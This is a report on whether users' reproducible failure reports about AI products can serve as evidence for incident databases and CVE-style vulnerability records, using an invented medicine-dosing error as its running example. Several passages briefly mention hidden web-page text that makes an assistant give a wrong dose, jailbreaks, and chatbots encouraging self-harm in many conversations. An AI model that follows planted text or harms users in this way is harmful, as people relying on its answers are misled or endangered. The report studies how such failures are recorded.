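# User-submitted reproducible failure reports as evidence for tracking AI incidents

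## What a user failure report is and what it might prove

A user failure report is a user's account of an AI product failing that includes at least the prompt (the words the user typed), the output, the product and the time. People post these reports on social media and forums, or send them to the company concerned. Others then try the same prompt in the same product, or in a rival's, and add their results. Several organisations keep databases of harms caused by AI systems or of defects in those systems, and user failure reports are an obvious source for them. But the reports are difficult to use because an AI assistant may answer the same question differently a minute later, and the company that runs it can change it without notice.

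In an invented example, a user asks an assistant, Product A, to convert one teaspoon of children's medicine to millilitres. Product A answers 15, which is a tablespoon, instead of 5. Anyone who acted on that answer would give a child three times the intended dose. The user asks the question ten times in all, each time in a new conversation, and posts the results. A second user tries it two weeks later. Other people try it on Product B, an app that another company built on the same model, and on Product C, whose model comes from a different developer.

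| Product (all figures invented) | Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, first user, 3 March 2026 | First developer's | 6 of 10 |
| A, second user, 17 March 2026 | First developer's, as far as anyone outside can tell | 2 of 10 |
| B, another company's app | First developer's | 5 of 10 |
| C | Different developer's | 1 of 10 |

A run is one attempt in a new conversation. A rerun is a later attempt, by the same person or someone else, to reproduce the reported failure. The failure rate is the share of runs that fail. For Product A, it was 60% on 3 March and 20% on 17 March.

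### What stands between the prompt and the answer

The invented figures could come from the models or from several other layers of the products. If they come from the models, a simple explanation is that the first developer's model is bad at teaspoons, the developer partly fixed it in mid-March, and the other developer's model is better.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training. A user sees only a label, which can refer to more than one model. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the menu entry "GPT-6" referred to GPT-6 Sol at four of its settings and to a different model, GPT-6 Astra, at the top setting. A label can also cover successive versions of a model, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 and kept the name.

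Given a text, the weights yield a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random. This is the most familiar source of nondeterminism, which means that the same input gives different outputs on different runs. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns developers to expect it by default. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, as Anthropic's *Glossary* puts it. If z is the raw score that the model gives a token and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

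p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the medicine answer comes down to a choice between "5" and "15", and "5" scores 0.4 higher (these numbers are also invented). With the same weights, the product would wrongly answer 15 in about 40% of runs at temperature 1, 31% at 0.5, and 12% at 0.2. At temperature zero the software always picks the top-scoring token, which would remove the error here, but a model that scored "15" higher would then be wrong every time.

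Even temperature zero does not make answers fully repeatable, as Real Python points out. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which a server adds numbers slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Ordinary users of a chat product usually can't set the temperature. Developers, who reach a model through an API (an interface for their own software), may not be able to either. For example, Anthropic's API rejects any value except 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

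Server bugs can degrade answers more than rounding differences do. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's assistant Claude complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that three separate bugs were the cause. One misdirected requests, including 16% of those to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another corrupted output on some servers that used Google's TPU chips. The third was a compiler error that affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, so the complaints "didn't point to any single cause", in the company's words. Someone whose rerun went to an unaffected server would have got a good answer and might reasonably have doubted the original report. Even so, in *Model output quality* (2025),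 a notice on its status page, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Routing is a product's automatic choice of which model, setting or server handles a request. TechRadar reported that earlier in 2026 ChatGPT had a switch, on by default, that let it pick a version of the model to suit the complexity of the question. By October many paying users chose how long the model should think, but ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety, and it might continue with another model once a user reached a limit. If a user runs the same prompt ten times and reaches a limit at the seventh, the last few runs may therefore come from a different model.

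The provider puts its own text, called the system prompt, in front of the user's words before they reach the model. The writer Drew Breunig compares the system prompt to a settings page. It may set the tone, define the tools the model can use, and supply facts missing from the training data. Users mostly cannot read it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, and that version applies to some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions used in other chats. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, so a company that builds an app like Product B on the API supplies its own instructions. Engineers use the term "harness" for all the software around a model, including its instructions, memory, tools and settings. Products A and B use the same model with different harnesses.

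Users control part of the harness. Many assistants accept standing instructions ("keep answers short", "I live in Australia"), and some remember earlier conversations. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* opens with two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question about OpenAI's API and got opposite answers, one yes and one no. It considers whether the wording or the custom instructions explained the difference, and either could have. Even one extra space in a prompt can change the output, according to OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?*, so it is better to copy a prompt exactly than to retype it.

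Tools are the remaining layer. A product that uses a calculator or looks up a conversion table on the web may answer the medicine question correctly where the model alone gets it wrong. A user who turns on web search in Claude also changes the system prompt.

The user in the example can therefore record the prompt, the answer, the time, the product's label and the personal settings, and can usually tell whether the assistant searched the web. The user cannot see the exact weights, the server, the route or most of the hidden instructions. Developers get a little more information. OpenAI has included a "system fingerprint" in API responses, a code that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration.

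### Incident, issue, hazard, flaw and vulnerability

Whether the wrong conversion belongs in a database depends partly on what happened next, which the example leaves open. The user may have noticed the error and given the right dose. A visiting nurse may have stepped in after the user measured out 15 ml. Or the child may have swallowed the 15 ml and fallen ill.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harmful events involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It defines an issue as a possible harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. Under these definitions, a chatbot's wrong answer that no one relies on would usually be an issue or a mere product error. Near harm requires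 a chain of events that could readily have ended badly but was interrupted by something outside the system, such as the nurse. Events stopped by a built-in safeguard working as intended do not qualify.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for events that directly or indirectly lead to harm. It classes events that "could plausibly lead" to harm, including near misses, as hazards. The case in which the nurse intervened is therefore an incident under the AIID's definition but a hazard under the OECD's, and anyone who compares totals from the two has to allow for that difference.

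The term "vulnerability" comes from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives a public number to each known weakness in a product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows a breach of security policy. Behaviour without a security impact should not qualify, and a bad unit conversion has none, even if the child goes to hospital. The case for calling it a vulnerability would be stronger if an outsider could plant the figure 15 in a web page and have the assistant repeat it.

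Researchers have broadened the term "flaw" to cover what this leaves out. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. This definition works only where a developer has written down the intent and scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This wording is close to the second half of the CVE definition but covers much more than "security policy". The medicine answer is a flaw under this definition whatever happens to the child.

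| Ending (invented) | AIID | OECD | FLARE-AI | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User notices the error | Usually an issue or product error | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Flaw | Not a vulnerability |
| Nurse steps in | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Flaw | Not a vulnerability |
| Child falls ill | Incident | Incident | Flaw and incident | Not a vulnerability |

Longpre and colleagues, however, count policy violations as incidents, alongside harm and loss. If Product A's provider had a rule against wrong dosing advice, the answer alone might count as an incident.

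### Four claims that a report may support

A user who posts the wrong answer may be claiming any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the failure happened once: on 3 March 2026, Product A told this user that a teaspoon holds 15 ml. A single run is enough to prove this if the record is genuine, and correct reruns cannot refute it, but how much one wrong answer matters is less clear. Cattell and colleagues assume that everyone expects machine-learning systems to make mistakes. In their example, a report of one missed email is of little use to a spam filter's vendor, but a repeatable way to get past the filter is valuable. They accept that some failures are so serious that a single occurrence counts, but they offer no general test and leave the judgement to case-by-case evaluation. A tripled dose for a child seems a fair candidate.

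A claim about how often the failure happens needs the number of attempts. A screenshot of a wrong answer doesn't show that number, since the user may have asked once or forty times. "6 of 10" is much more informative, although with so few runs luck could account for a good part of the gap between 6 and 2. Even a low rate can matter. If a thousand people a day asked Product C the question and one in ten got the wrong figure, a hundred people a day would read a tripled dose.

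A claim that a failure happens in a named system has to specify the system. Atherton and McGregor include the interfaces, tools, data and human operators around a model where these are relevant, so Products A and B are two systems. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, yet most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Some names are designed to refer to different models over time. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, "chat-latest" is a pointer to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and OpenAI moved it on 6 August 2026 and again on 7 October. Cattell and colleagues add that end users cannot see versions, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once a company has repaired it. The drop to 2 of 10 on 17 March might therefore mean that the first report was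 right and that someone acted on it.

The most ambitious claim is that a named part caused the failure, and establishing this is called attribution. In the invented figures, the shared model is a plausible cause because A and B went wrong in 6 and 5 runs out of ten and C in only one, but this doesn't establish that the model was responsible. The second user's result for Product A is closer to C's than to B's. If Product B reaches the model through the first developer's API, then A and B probably share servers as well as weights, and a server fault could show up in both. Anthropic's 2025 bugs, for example, affected its own chat site, its API and its coding tool. Product C may also have failed less often because it used a calculator. Settling the question requires changing one layer while keeping the others fixed. Users can do that with their own settings, but only the company can do it for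 most of the other layers.

People who work on AI failures disagree about which of these claims a public record should carry. Editors of incident databases want a documented event with harm or near harm, so they would mainly ask what happened to the child. The CVE Program records distinct weaknesses that affect security and that a supplier can fix one by one. Longpre and colleagues would accept every flaw, whether or not it has caused harm yet, on a standard form that can go to several recipients at once. Others would pool large numbers of unverified reports, because they think a pattern can be informative even when no single report is reliable. Some would rely on the companies that hold the logs, because only those companies can look up which model, server and instructions produced the answer.

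## The case for recording only documented harm: AI incident databases

Commercial aviation is the usual model for a database of AI incidents. Airlines and regulators archive and study accidents and close calls, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to *Defining an "AI Incident"* from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the AIID in 2018 as a spreadsheet because companies were repeating one another's mistakes with AI and nobody kept a shared record. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk to a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) explained that he chose the word "incident" because "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" leave out intentional harm, and "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" do not describe events.

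A record of events remains good evidence when products change, because an event only has to have happened once. Suppose that in the invented example the child fell ill on 3 March. Product A may have answered correctly ever since, and nobody may be able to reproduce the wrong answer, but the hospital's record of the child's triple dose is still just as strong. Anyone who keeps a list of defects, by contrast, has to check whether each one still exists.

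Requiring documented harm also keeps the number of reports manageable. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025) that a chatbot with millions of monthly users can mislead thousands of people even if it rarely makes things up. An archive of every wrong answer would mostly contain answers that nobody acted on.

Many harms involve no defect. A voice-cloning tool that a fraudster uses to imitate someone's grandson is working as its makers intended, so a list of malfunctions would miss the fraud. This category is large, since systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that classifies the AIID's records.

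*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists uses for incident information, including preventing repeats, spotting new risks, testing safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. Insurers in particular need data on losses, which a collection of wrong answers doesn't provide.

### How the AIID's editors decide

The second version of the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026, is based on the principle that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm, and its editors do not rule on whether every claim is true. Atherton and McGregor therefore want titles to include words such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" until a court or regulator has made a finding or the company has admitted the event. The principle suits a small operation, and the database lists only Atherton and McGregor as incident editors.

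In the AIID, a "report" is one source document, such as an article, court filing or social-media post. An "incident" is the editors' short account of an event, and any number of reports can support it. A second newspaper story or a later lawsuit about the same event adds a report to the existing incident.

Editors ask five questions before they create an incident record. Here are plausible answers for the medicine example, first for the user's post alone and then for a case in which a parent relied on the AI's answer and the child fell ill.

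| Question | The post alone (invented) | The child falls ill (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | A dated wrong answer, but nothing happened to anyone | Yes |
| Is there an identifiable AI system? | Yes, Product A | Yes, Product A |
| Did the system help to cause the harm? | No harm to explain | Yes, if the parent relied on the answer |
| Is there harm or credible near harm? | No | Yes |
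| Is the evidence adequate? | Perhaps, for the answer | Only if a source also supports the illness |

The editors use a but-for test for causation, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause. A case passes if a parent measured out 15 ml because Product A gave that figure, even if the correct dose was on the bottle, but fails if the parent read a correct answer and picked up the wrong spoon. Paeth and colleagues concede that the true answer may be unattainable because the test is about something that did not happen.

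Near harm also has to be documented. The case where the nurse steps in would qualify only if somebody recorded both the danger and the intervention. A family that pours the medicine away after a warning has little reason to write this down.

The guide presumptively excludes much of what chatbot users complain about. It excludes model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting. It also excludes routine downtime and degraded performance, unless someone documents a meaningful consequence. Thousands of complaints about an outage may show that it was widespread, but Atherton and McGregor do not accept scale as a substitute for harm. By this standard, most of the 2025 complaints about worse answers from Claude would not have qualified for the database, even though real bugs caused them.

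The bar for harm is otherwise fairly low. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, and so can a court filing that a law firm had to correct. An invented citation is an incident if it reaches the court in a brief, but is normally a product error or an issue if a lawyer catches it in a draft.

The separate category of issues was created because, two years after the public launch, submissions that did not meet the criteria for incidents had piled up in the review queue (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). Paeth and colleagues plan to align "issues" with the OECD's "hazards".

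### What a user's post can contribute

Editors need a baseline report, meaning the source on which they first build an incident. Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates in this order:

1. A primary public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure.
2. An independent account with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable public address.
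3. A specialised or local source with facts that are unavailable elsewhere.
4. A firsthand social-media post, when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it.

The entry on firsthand posts comes with a warning to avoid screenshots and reposts whose origin can't be traced. A user who wants a report to count should therefore leave the original post up, under the account that made it, and save a copy. A cropped image that strangers have passed around is much weaker evidence, even if it shows the same words.

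If the child in the example fell ill, a regulator's notice or a local newspaper story would make a better baseline than the post. The record could still include the post as an additional report, and it would probably be the only one with the exact prompt and answer. The failure rate would hardly matter, because none of the five questions concerns how often a prompt fails. "6 of 10" would help an editor only as a sign that the user's account was believable.

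The AIID calls a distinct event a variant of a known incident if it involves the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. Paeth and colleagues wanted an efficient way to handle products that fail many people in the same way, such as a translation service that repeatedly shows gender bias. If a second child fell ill after another parent put the same question to Product A, that would be a variant. A case involving Product B, which counts as a different system, would more likely be a "related incident". The second user's reruns on 17 March would be neither, because nobody took any medicine.

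Drift makes the variant rule less reliable because a system can change while keeping its name. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. Editors who work from news stories often know only the brand, so they may treat different systems as the same one because they share a name.

The AIID's website encourages people to submit an event if they are unsure whether it qualifies, but few members of the public seem to do so. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, with 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Atherton alone has contributed 3,336, according to the site's leaderboard. Most submissions are news articles, and most contributors simply send in one they have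 come across.

### Other repositories, and labelling by machine

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is the database most similar to the AIID. Both accept submissions from anyone, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes news and trade media as the main source for both. The AIAAIC's scope is wider because it includes controversies, which need not involve an identifiable harm. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the AIAAIC had 905 entries in May 2024, when the AIID had 657.

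The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically. The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels the AIID's incidents by risk, cause and severity, but collects none itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* directs anyone with a new case to the AIID.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody yet; software gathers news | Nobody; it reuses AIID records |
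| What gets in | Alleged harm or near harm; issues separately | Incidents and controversies relating to AI | News events that language models label as incidents or hazards | AIID incidents |
| Who checks | Human editors | Reviewers, before publication | Language models | Language models, with human spot checks |
| How duplicates merge | Editors attach new sources to the existing incident | Each case has its own number | A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar | As in the AIID |
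| Size | 1,460 incidents (Mengesha and colleagues); 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor) | 905 entries in May 2024 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (Mengesha and colleagues) | 1,600 incidents |

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD has used language models to fill its monitor since November 2024. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same occurrence into "events", and passes on the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards events that look irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

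The models then label each article, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an "incident" with three articles becomes a hazard if the models label two of them as hazards. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as severity from three articles by different outlets. To find duplicates, the software retrieves the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any of them matches it. The OECD gives two different figures for how many incidents or hazards this process finds a day, around 10 and 30.

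The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Its account of the current method doesn't include error rates, although it published some for the classifier it used before November 2024. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of the cases that classifier flagged as AI incidents were incidents, and it caught 90% of the incidents in the test set. It identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time.

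The monitor can undercount incidents. It lists the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* as a single incident, although the underlying news was that an observatory had counted more than 300 incidents in one month. The monitor can also overcount, because it gathers articles about an event for only four days, and a story that appears later is likely to become a separate event.

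Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect on one topic, US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries in the monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The nearly tenfold rise in raw entries came mostly from the way the monitor groups news.

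Human reviewers can also disagree about how to label incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two reviewers independently classified ten AIID incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After the team rewrote some of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reviewers' agreed labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. That is encouraging, but the sample was tiny and the team tuned the instructions on the same ten cases. The models' labels also varied between attempts. Over three attempts at each incident, Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent and Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

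### What reliance on the news leaves out

Critics complain mainly that news-based databases miss ordinary technical failures and are slow. Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions. Losses compound from stage to stage. If half of the remaining cases got through each stage (an invented figure), fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database.

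The selection process heavily favours some cases. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States and draws a company response is very likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be, because no single victim has the means to pursue it and no journalist hears of it. A wrong unit conversion is easier to see than a biased credit score, but it is dull, and most people who spot one will correct it and move on. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the AIID over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and that missing records are not evidence that no incidents occurred.

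This bias makes trends hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Products may have become more reliable, but AI-enabled fraud also grew over those years, and journalists may prefer to cover deepfakes rather than arithmetic mistakes. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper based on the organization's own monitor, sensibly presents its findings as patterns of media coverage.

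Mengesha and colleagues also estimated what the databases were missing on chatbots and self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published rates with chatbot usage figures and estimated that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, so it could be far off, but no plausible correction would bring it near the number of AIID entries.

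The same exercise shows why an incident count is a poor measure of safety. Conversations in which users sought help with such thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million. On these figures, the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, even though the number of database entries rose.

A user can post a failure within minutes, whereas news articles about an incident may appear months or years after it, and editors then need time to process them. Atherton and McGregor even provide a template for a note explaining a long gap between an event and its entry in the AIID. The delay hardly matters to a historian, but it can make the record useless to someone who wants to check a failure before the company changes the product. In the invented example, Product A was already giving far fewer wrong answers after two weeks.

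One proposed remedy is compulsory reporting. At the workshop where McGregor spoke, slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggested that a mandatory repository under federal oversight would bring in first-hand, validated reports. Existing laws require much less. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 make companies report only certain serious cases, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports.

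Paeth and colleagues, writing as editors of the AIID, reply that compulsion would not remove the uncertainty. A developer may not know how a customer has adapted its model, and logs may be incomplete, corrupted or lost. Even a complete log would not show what would have happened without the AI system. They point out that aviation and cybersecurity investigators also work with missing facts. They therefore want editors to record uncertainty openly instead of waiting for it to be resolved. One classification scheme used with the AIID does this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeping the text that supports the judgement.

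This is a good answer to the objection that incident records lack technical detail. It is a weaker answer for failures that never become records, since an editor cannot mark a cause as "potential" in a case that no journalist covered. Mengesha and colleagues offer the more limited defence that even a patchy database gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

### Why companies and governments have not filled the gap

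In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, an essay published in June, McGregor (2026) recalls that he meant the AIID to rely on the news only at first. He expected companies and governments to collect incidents themselves and share them, which is why he called the organisation behind the database the Responsible AI Collaborative. Eight years on, he writes, this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

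He says the companies stay silent because they fear liability. A person suing for damages has to show harm, and a plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain an incident record that documents it. The companies are best placed to explain a failure, but this gives them a strong reason not to write the explanation down. He thinks the risk has grown since a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction in March 2026, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting.

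Companies do keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues": user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, worded to avoid the language of harm. Most failure reports that users send to a company end up in this category. McGregor thinks this material is important and that policymakers have neglected it. But he advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. If Product A's developer did this with the medicine report, it might well fix the error, but outsiders would not learn about it.

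Governments face a political version of the same problem, because a public register of harms could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. McGregor argued in his talk that governments have their own interest in recording accidents and malfunctions because they use AI heavily. In his essay, he nevertheless advises them to start with security incidents, where companies already cooperate and the institutions exist, and to broaden their scope later. He sees some promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress that June, which would define the competing terms and open a path to federal incident reporting. Starting with security is probably the quickest way to get an official system running, but it would delay coverage of failures that involve no attack, such as Product A's wrong dose of children's medicine.

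## The case for recording only distinct, fixable weaknesses: the CVE system

The CVE list has been a public record of computer security weaknesses since 1999, and a weakness can be added before it has harmed anyone. Each weakness has a number, so its finder, the supplier and the product's users can be sure they are discussing the same one. The list had over 300,000 records by January 2026, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), an analysis by Tod Beardsley, who sits on the CVE programme's board.

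The main reason to keep the list narrow is that people act on its entries. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that detects a web server running Apache 2.2.31, looks up that version and finds that it needs a patch for CVE-2017-9788. US federal civilian agencies must patch "known" vulnerabilities, which in practice means those with CVE numbers. An entry that nobody can act on therefore wastes time in every organisation that checks the list. The medicine error from the invented example would be such an entry, because a hospital's security team could not install anything to correct it.

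### How a report becomes a record

The CVE Program leaves most decisions to nearly 500 organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), each of which assigns numbers within an agreed scope. Many are suppliers that cover only their own products. Other organisations, called Roots, supervise groups of CNAs.

Suppose that the user in the example finds a security problem as well (this variation is also invented). A stranger can hide text in a web page that makes Product A answer 15 whenever it searches the web for the conversion. Under the CVE Program's current rules, the report would go through five steps:

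1. **Notice.** The user tells Product A's supplier. If the supplier is a CNA, it has a "right of first refusal", meaning the first opportunity to assign a number.
2. **Determination.** The supplier decides whether the problem is a vulnerability. If the problem is already public and the supplier refuses to assign a number, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root makes the decision. If the problem is still secret and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the user has to open a dispute.
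3. **Assignment.** The supplier reserves a number. If it has refused and the Root finds that there is a vulnerability, the Root must get another CNA to assign one within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
4. **Publication.** Once a CNA has made a number public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record has to cite at least one other public source, such as the supplier's own security notice.
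5. **Dispute.** Anyone who disagrees with the decision or the record can challenge it.

The 72-hour limits are less strict than they appear. In January, the CVE Board (2026) discussed a case in which a supplier did not consider a researcher's finding a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the dispute on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. The Board clarified that the clock for assigning a number starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, so time spent arguing about that doesn't count. Under the August rules, the clock still starts when the Root learns of the refusal, so the same misunderstanding could recur.

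Many suppliers are not CNAs. For these, "CNAs of last resort" can assign numbers, and MITRE, the programme's secretariat, runs one of them. MITRE prefers to hear from the supplier, but it accepts a request from the person who found the problem if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. The finder must identify the affected product, categorise the weakness and state a good-faith belief that it is real and new. MITRE also handles cases where a supplier that assigns numbers only above a risk threshold refuses to assign one and the finder successfully disputes the refusal.

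Under the CVE Program's dispute policy (2022), the CNA has three business days to acknowledge a challenge and normally five more to decide it. The challenger can appeal to the Root and, in rare cases, to a council of Roots whose decision is final. If a challenge is valid but the CNA will not change the record, a CNA of last resort marks it "disputed" and adds the reasons.

Beardsley found only 120 disputed records among the roughly 40,000 with 2025 numbers, and another 18 that CNAs had withdrawn after a dispute. Withdrawal was much more common among the 2024 records, with 82 withdrawn and 105 still disputed. Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because most records are fine, or because the procedure is so laborious that only very annoyed people use it.

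### What coordinated disclosure adds

Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's supplier about a flaw first and agreeing when to make it public, so that the supplier has time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. A typical policy sets out how to report a flaw, how quickly the supplier will respond, how long everyone will keep it secret and how they will choose the publication date.

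The CVE Program neither follows nor requires any particular disclosure policy, though people often treat coordinated disclosure and CVE numbers as one system. Each CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) publishes its own policy, which must not prevent it from following the Program's rules. Since August, a CNA must also offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that would restrict assignment or publication. A CNA that doesn't gives up its right of first refusal.

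MITRE likewise leaves coordination to the finder and the supplier. If either goes public early, MITRE may still publish the record to help defenders. A user who has already posted a security flaw on social media may therefore still get a CVE number, although the supplier may be unhappy.

Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute observed that researchers who study attacks on machine-learning models tend to publish without warning anyone. They thought this would almost certainly clash with the security profession's norms, but declined to predict how the clash would end. Users who post failures behave much more like these researchers than like security professionals.

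### The rules that decide AI cases

Version 4.2.0 of the CNA rules took effect on 25 August 2026. "Must" marks a binding rule and "should" a recommendation. These are the provisions that matter most for AI failures:

| Rule | What it provides | Effect on a report about an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | Behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability | Excludes an ordinary wrong answer, however harmful |
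| 4.1.6 | Getting past an inherently imperfect detector should not count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw | Probably excludes most jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) |
| 4.1.9 | CNAs should consider whether a supplier could fix each problem independently | Helps decide how many records a group of failures needs |
| 4.2.2.1 | CNAs should assign a number if they have "reasonable evidence", the problem is or will be public, and it is within their scope | Sets no minimum number of reruns |
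| 4.2.3 | CNAs must not decide on the type of technology alone | "It's AI" is not a reason to refuse |
| 4.2.13 | Products that share vulnerable code must share a number | May put two apps with the same model in one record |
| 4.4.3 | A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number | Favours recording borderline cases |
| 4.5.3.10 | A CNA that marks a record as disputed must explain why | Allows a record to stand despite disagreement |
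| 5.1.3 | A record must identify at least one product by details such as supplier, name, version and date | A date may help where there is no version number |

Rule 4.4.3 does not help with the original medicine error, which clearly has no security impact. The hidden-text variation is harder to decide. A stranger would change what the user sees, which looks like damage to integrity, but the supplier might reply that Product A only repeated a bad web page, as any search tool can. If the CNA still couldn't decide, it should assign a number.

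"Reasonable evidence" is also a matter of judgement. A CNA could accept one well-documented run or ask for twenty. The CVE Program is stricter in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which covers leading AI companies that use their models to find flaws in other people's software. These companies have to provide reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding, partly because AI tools have flooded software maintainers with reports.

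Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning a number to a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists, and vulnerabilities in products that suppliers have abandoned can also qualify. Independent fixability mainly determines how many numbers to assign. Two problems should have separate numbers if a supplier could repair one and leave the other in place. If a CNA isn't sure, it should use a single number.

The default is different when the uncertainty is about two products. Suppose the hidden text works on both A and B. If the cause is shared code, A and B must share a number. If each has its own faulty code for reading web pages, or if the CNA doesn't know which is true, they should get separate numbers. Product C, which uses another developer's model, would probably need its own record.

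It is unclear whether a model's weights count as "code" for this purpose. Rule 4.2.14 could apply instead, since it covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, one number covers them all. For A and B, the outcome would then depend on whether any app could safely use the first developer's model to read web pages.

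### Should models have CVE numbers?

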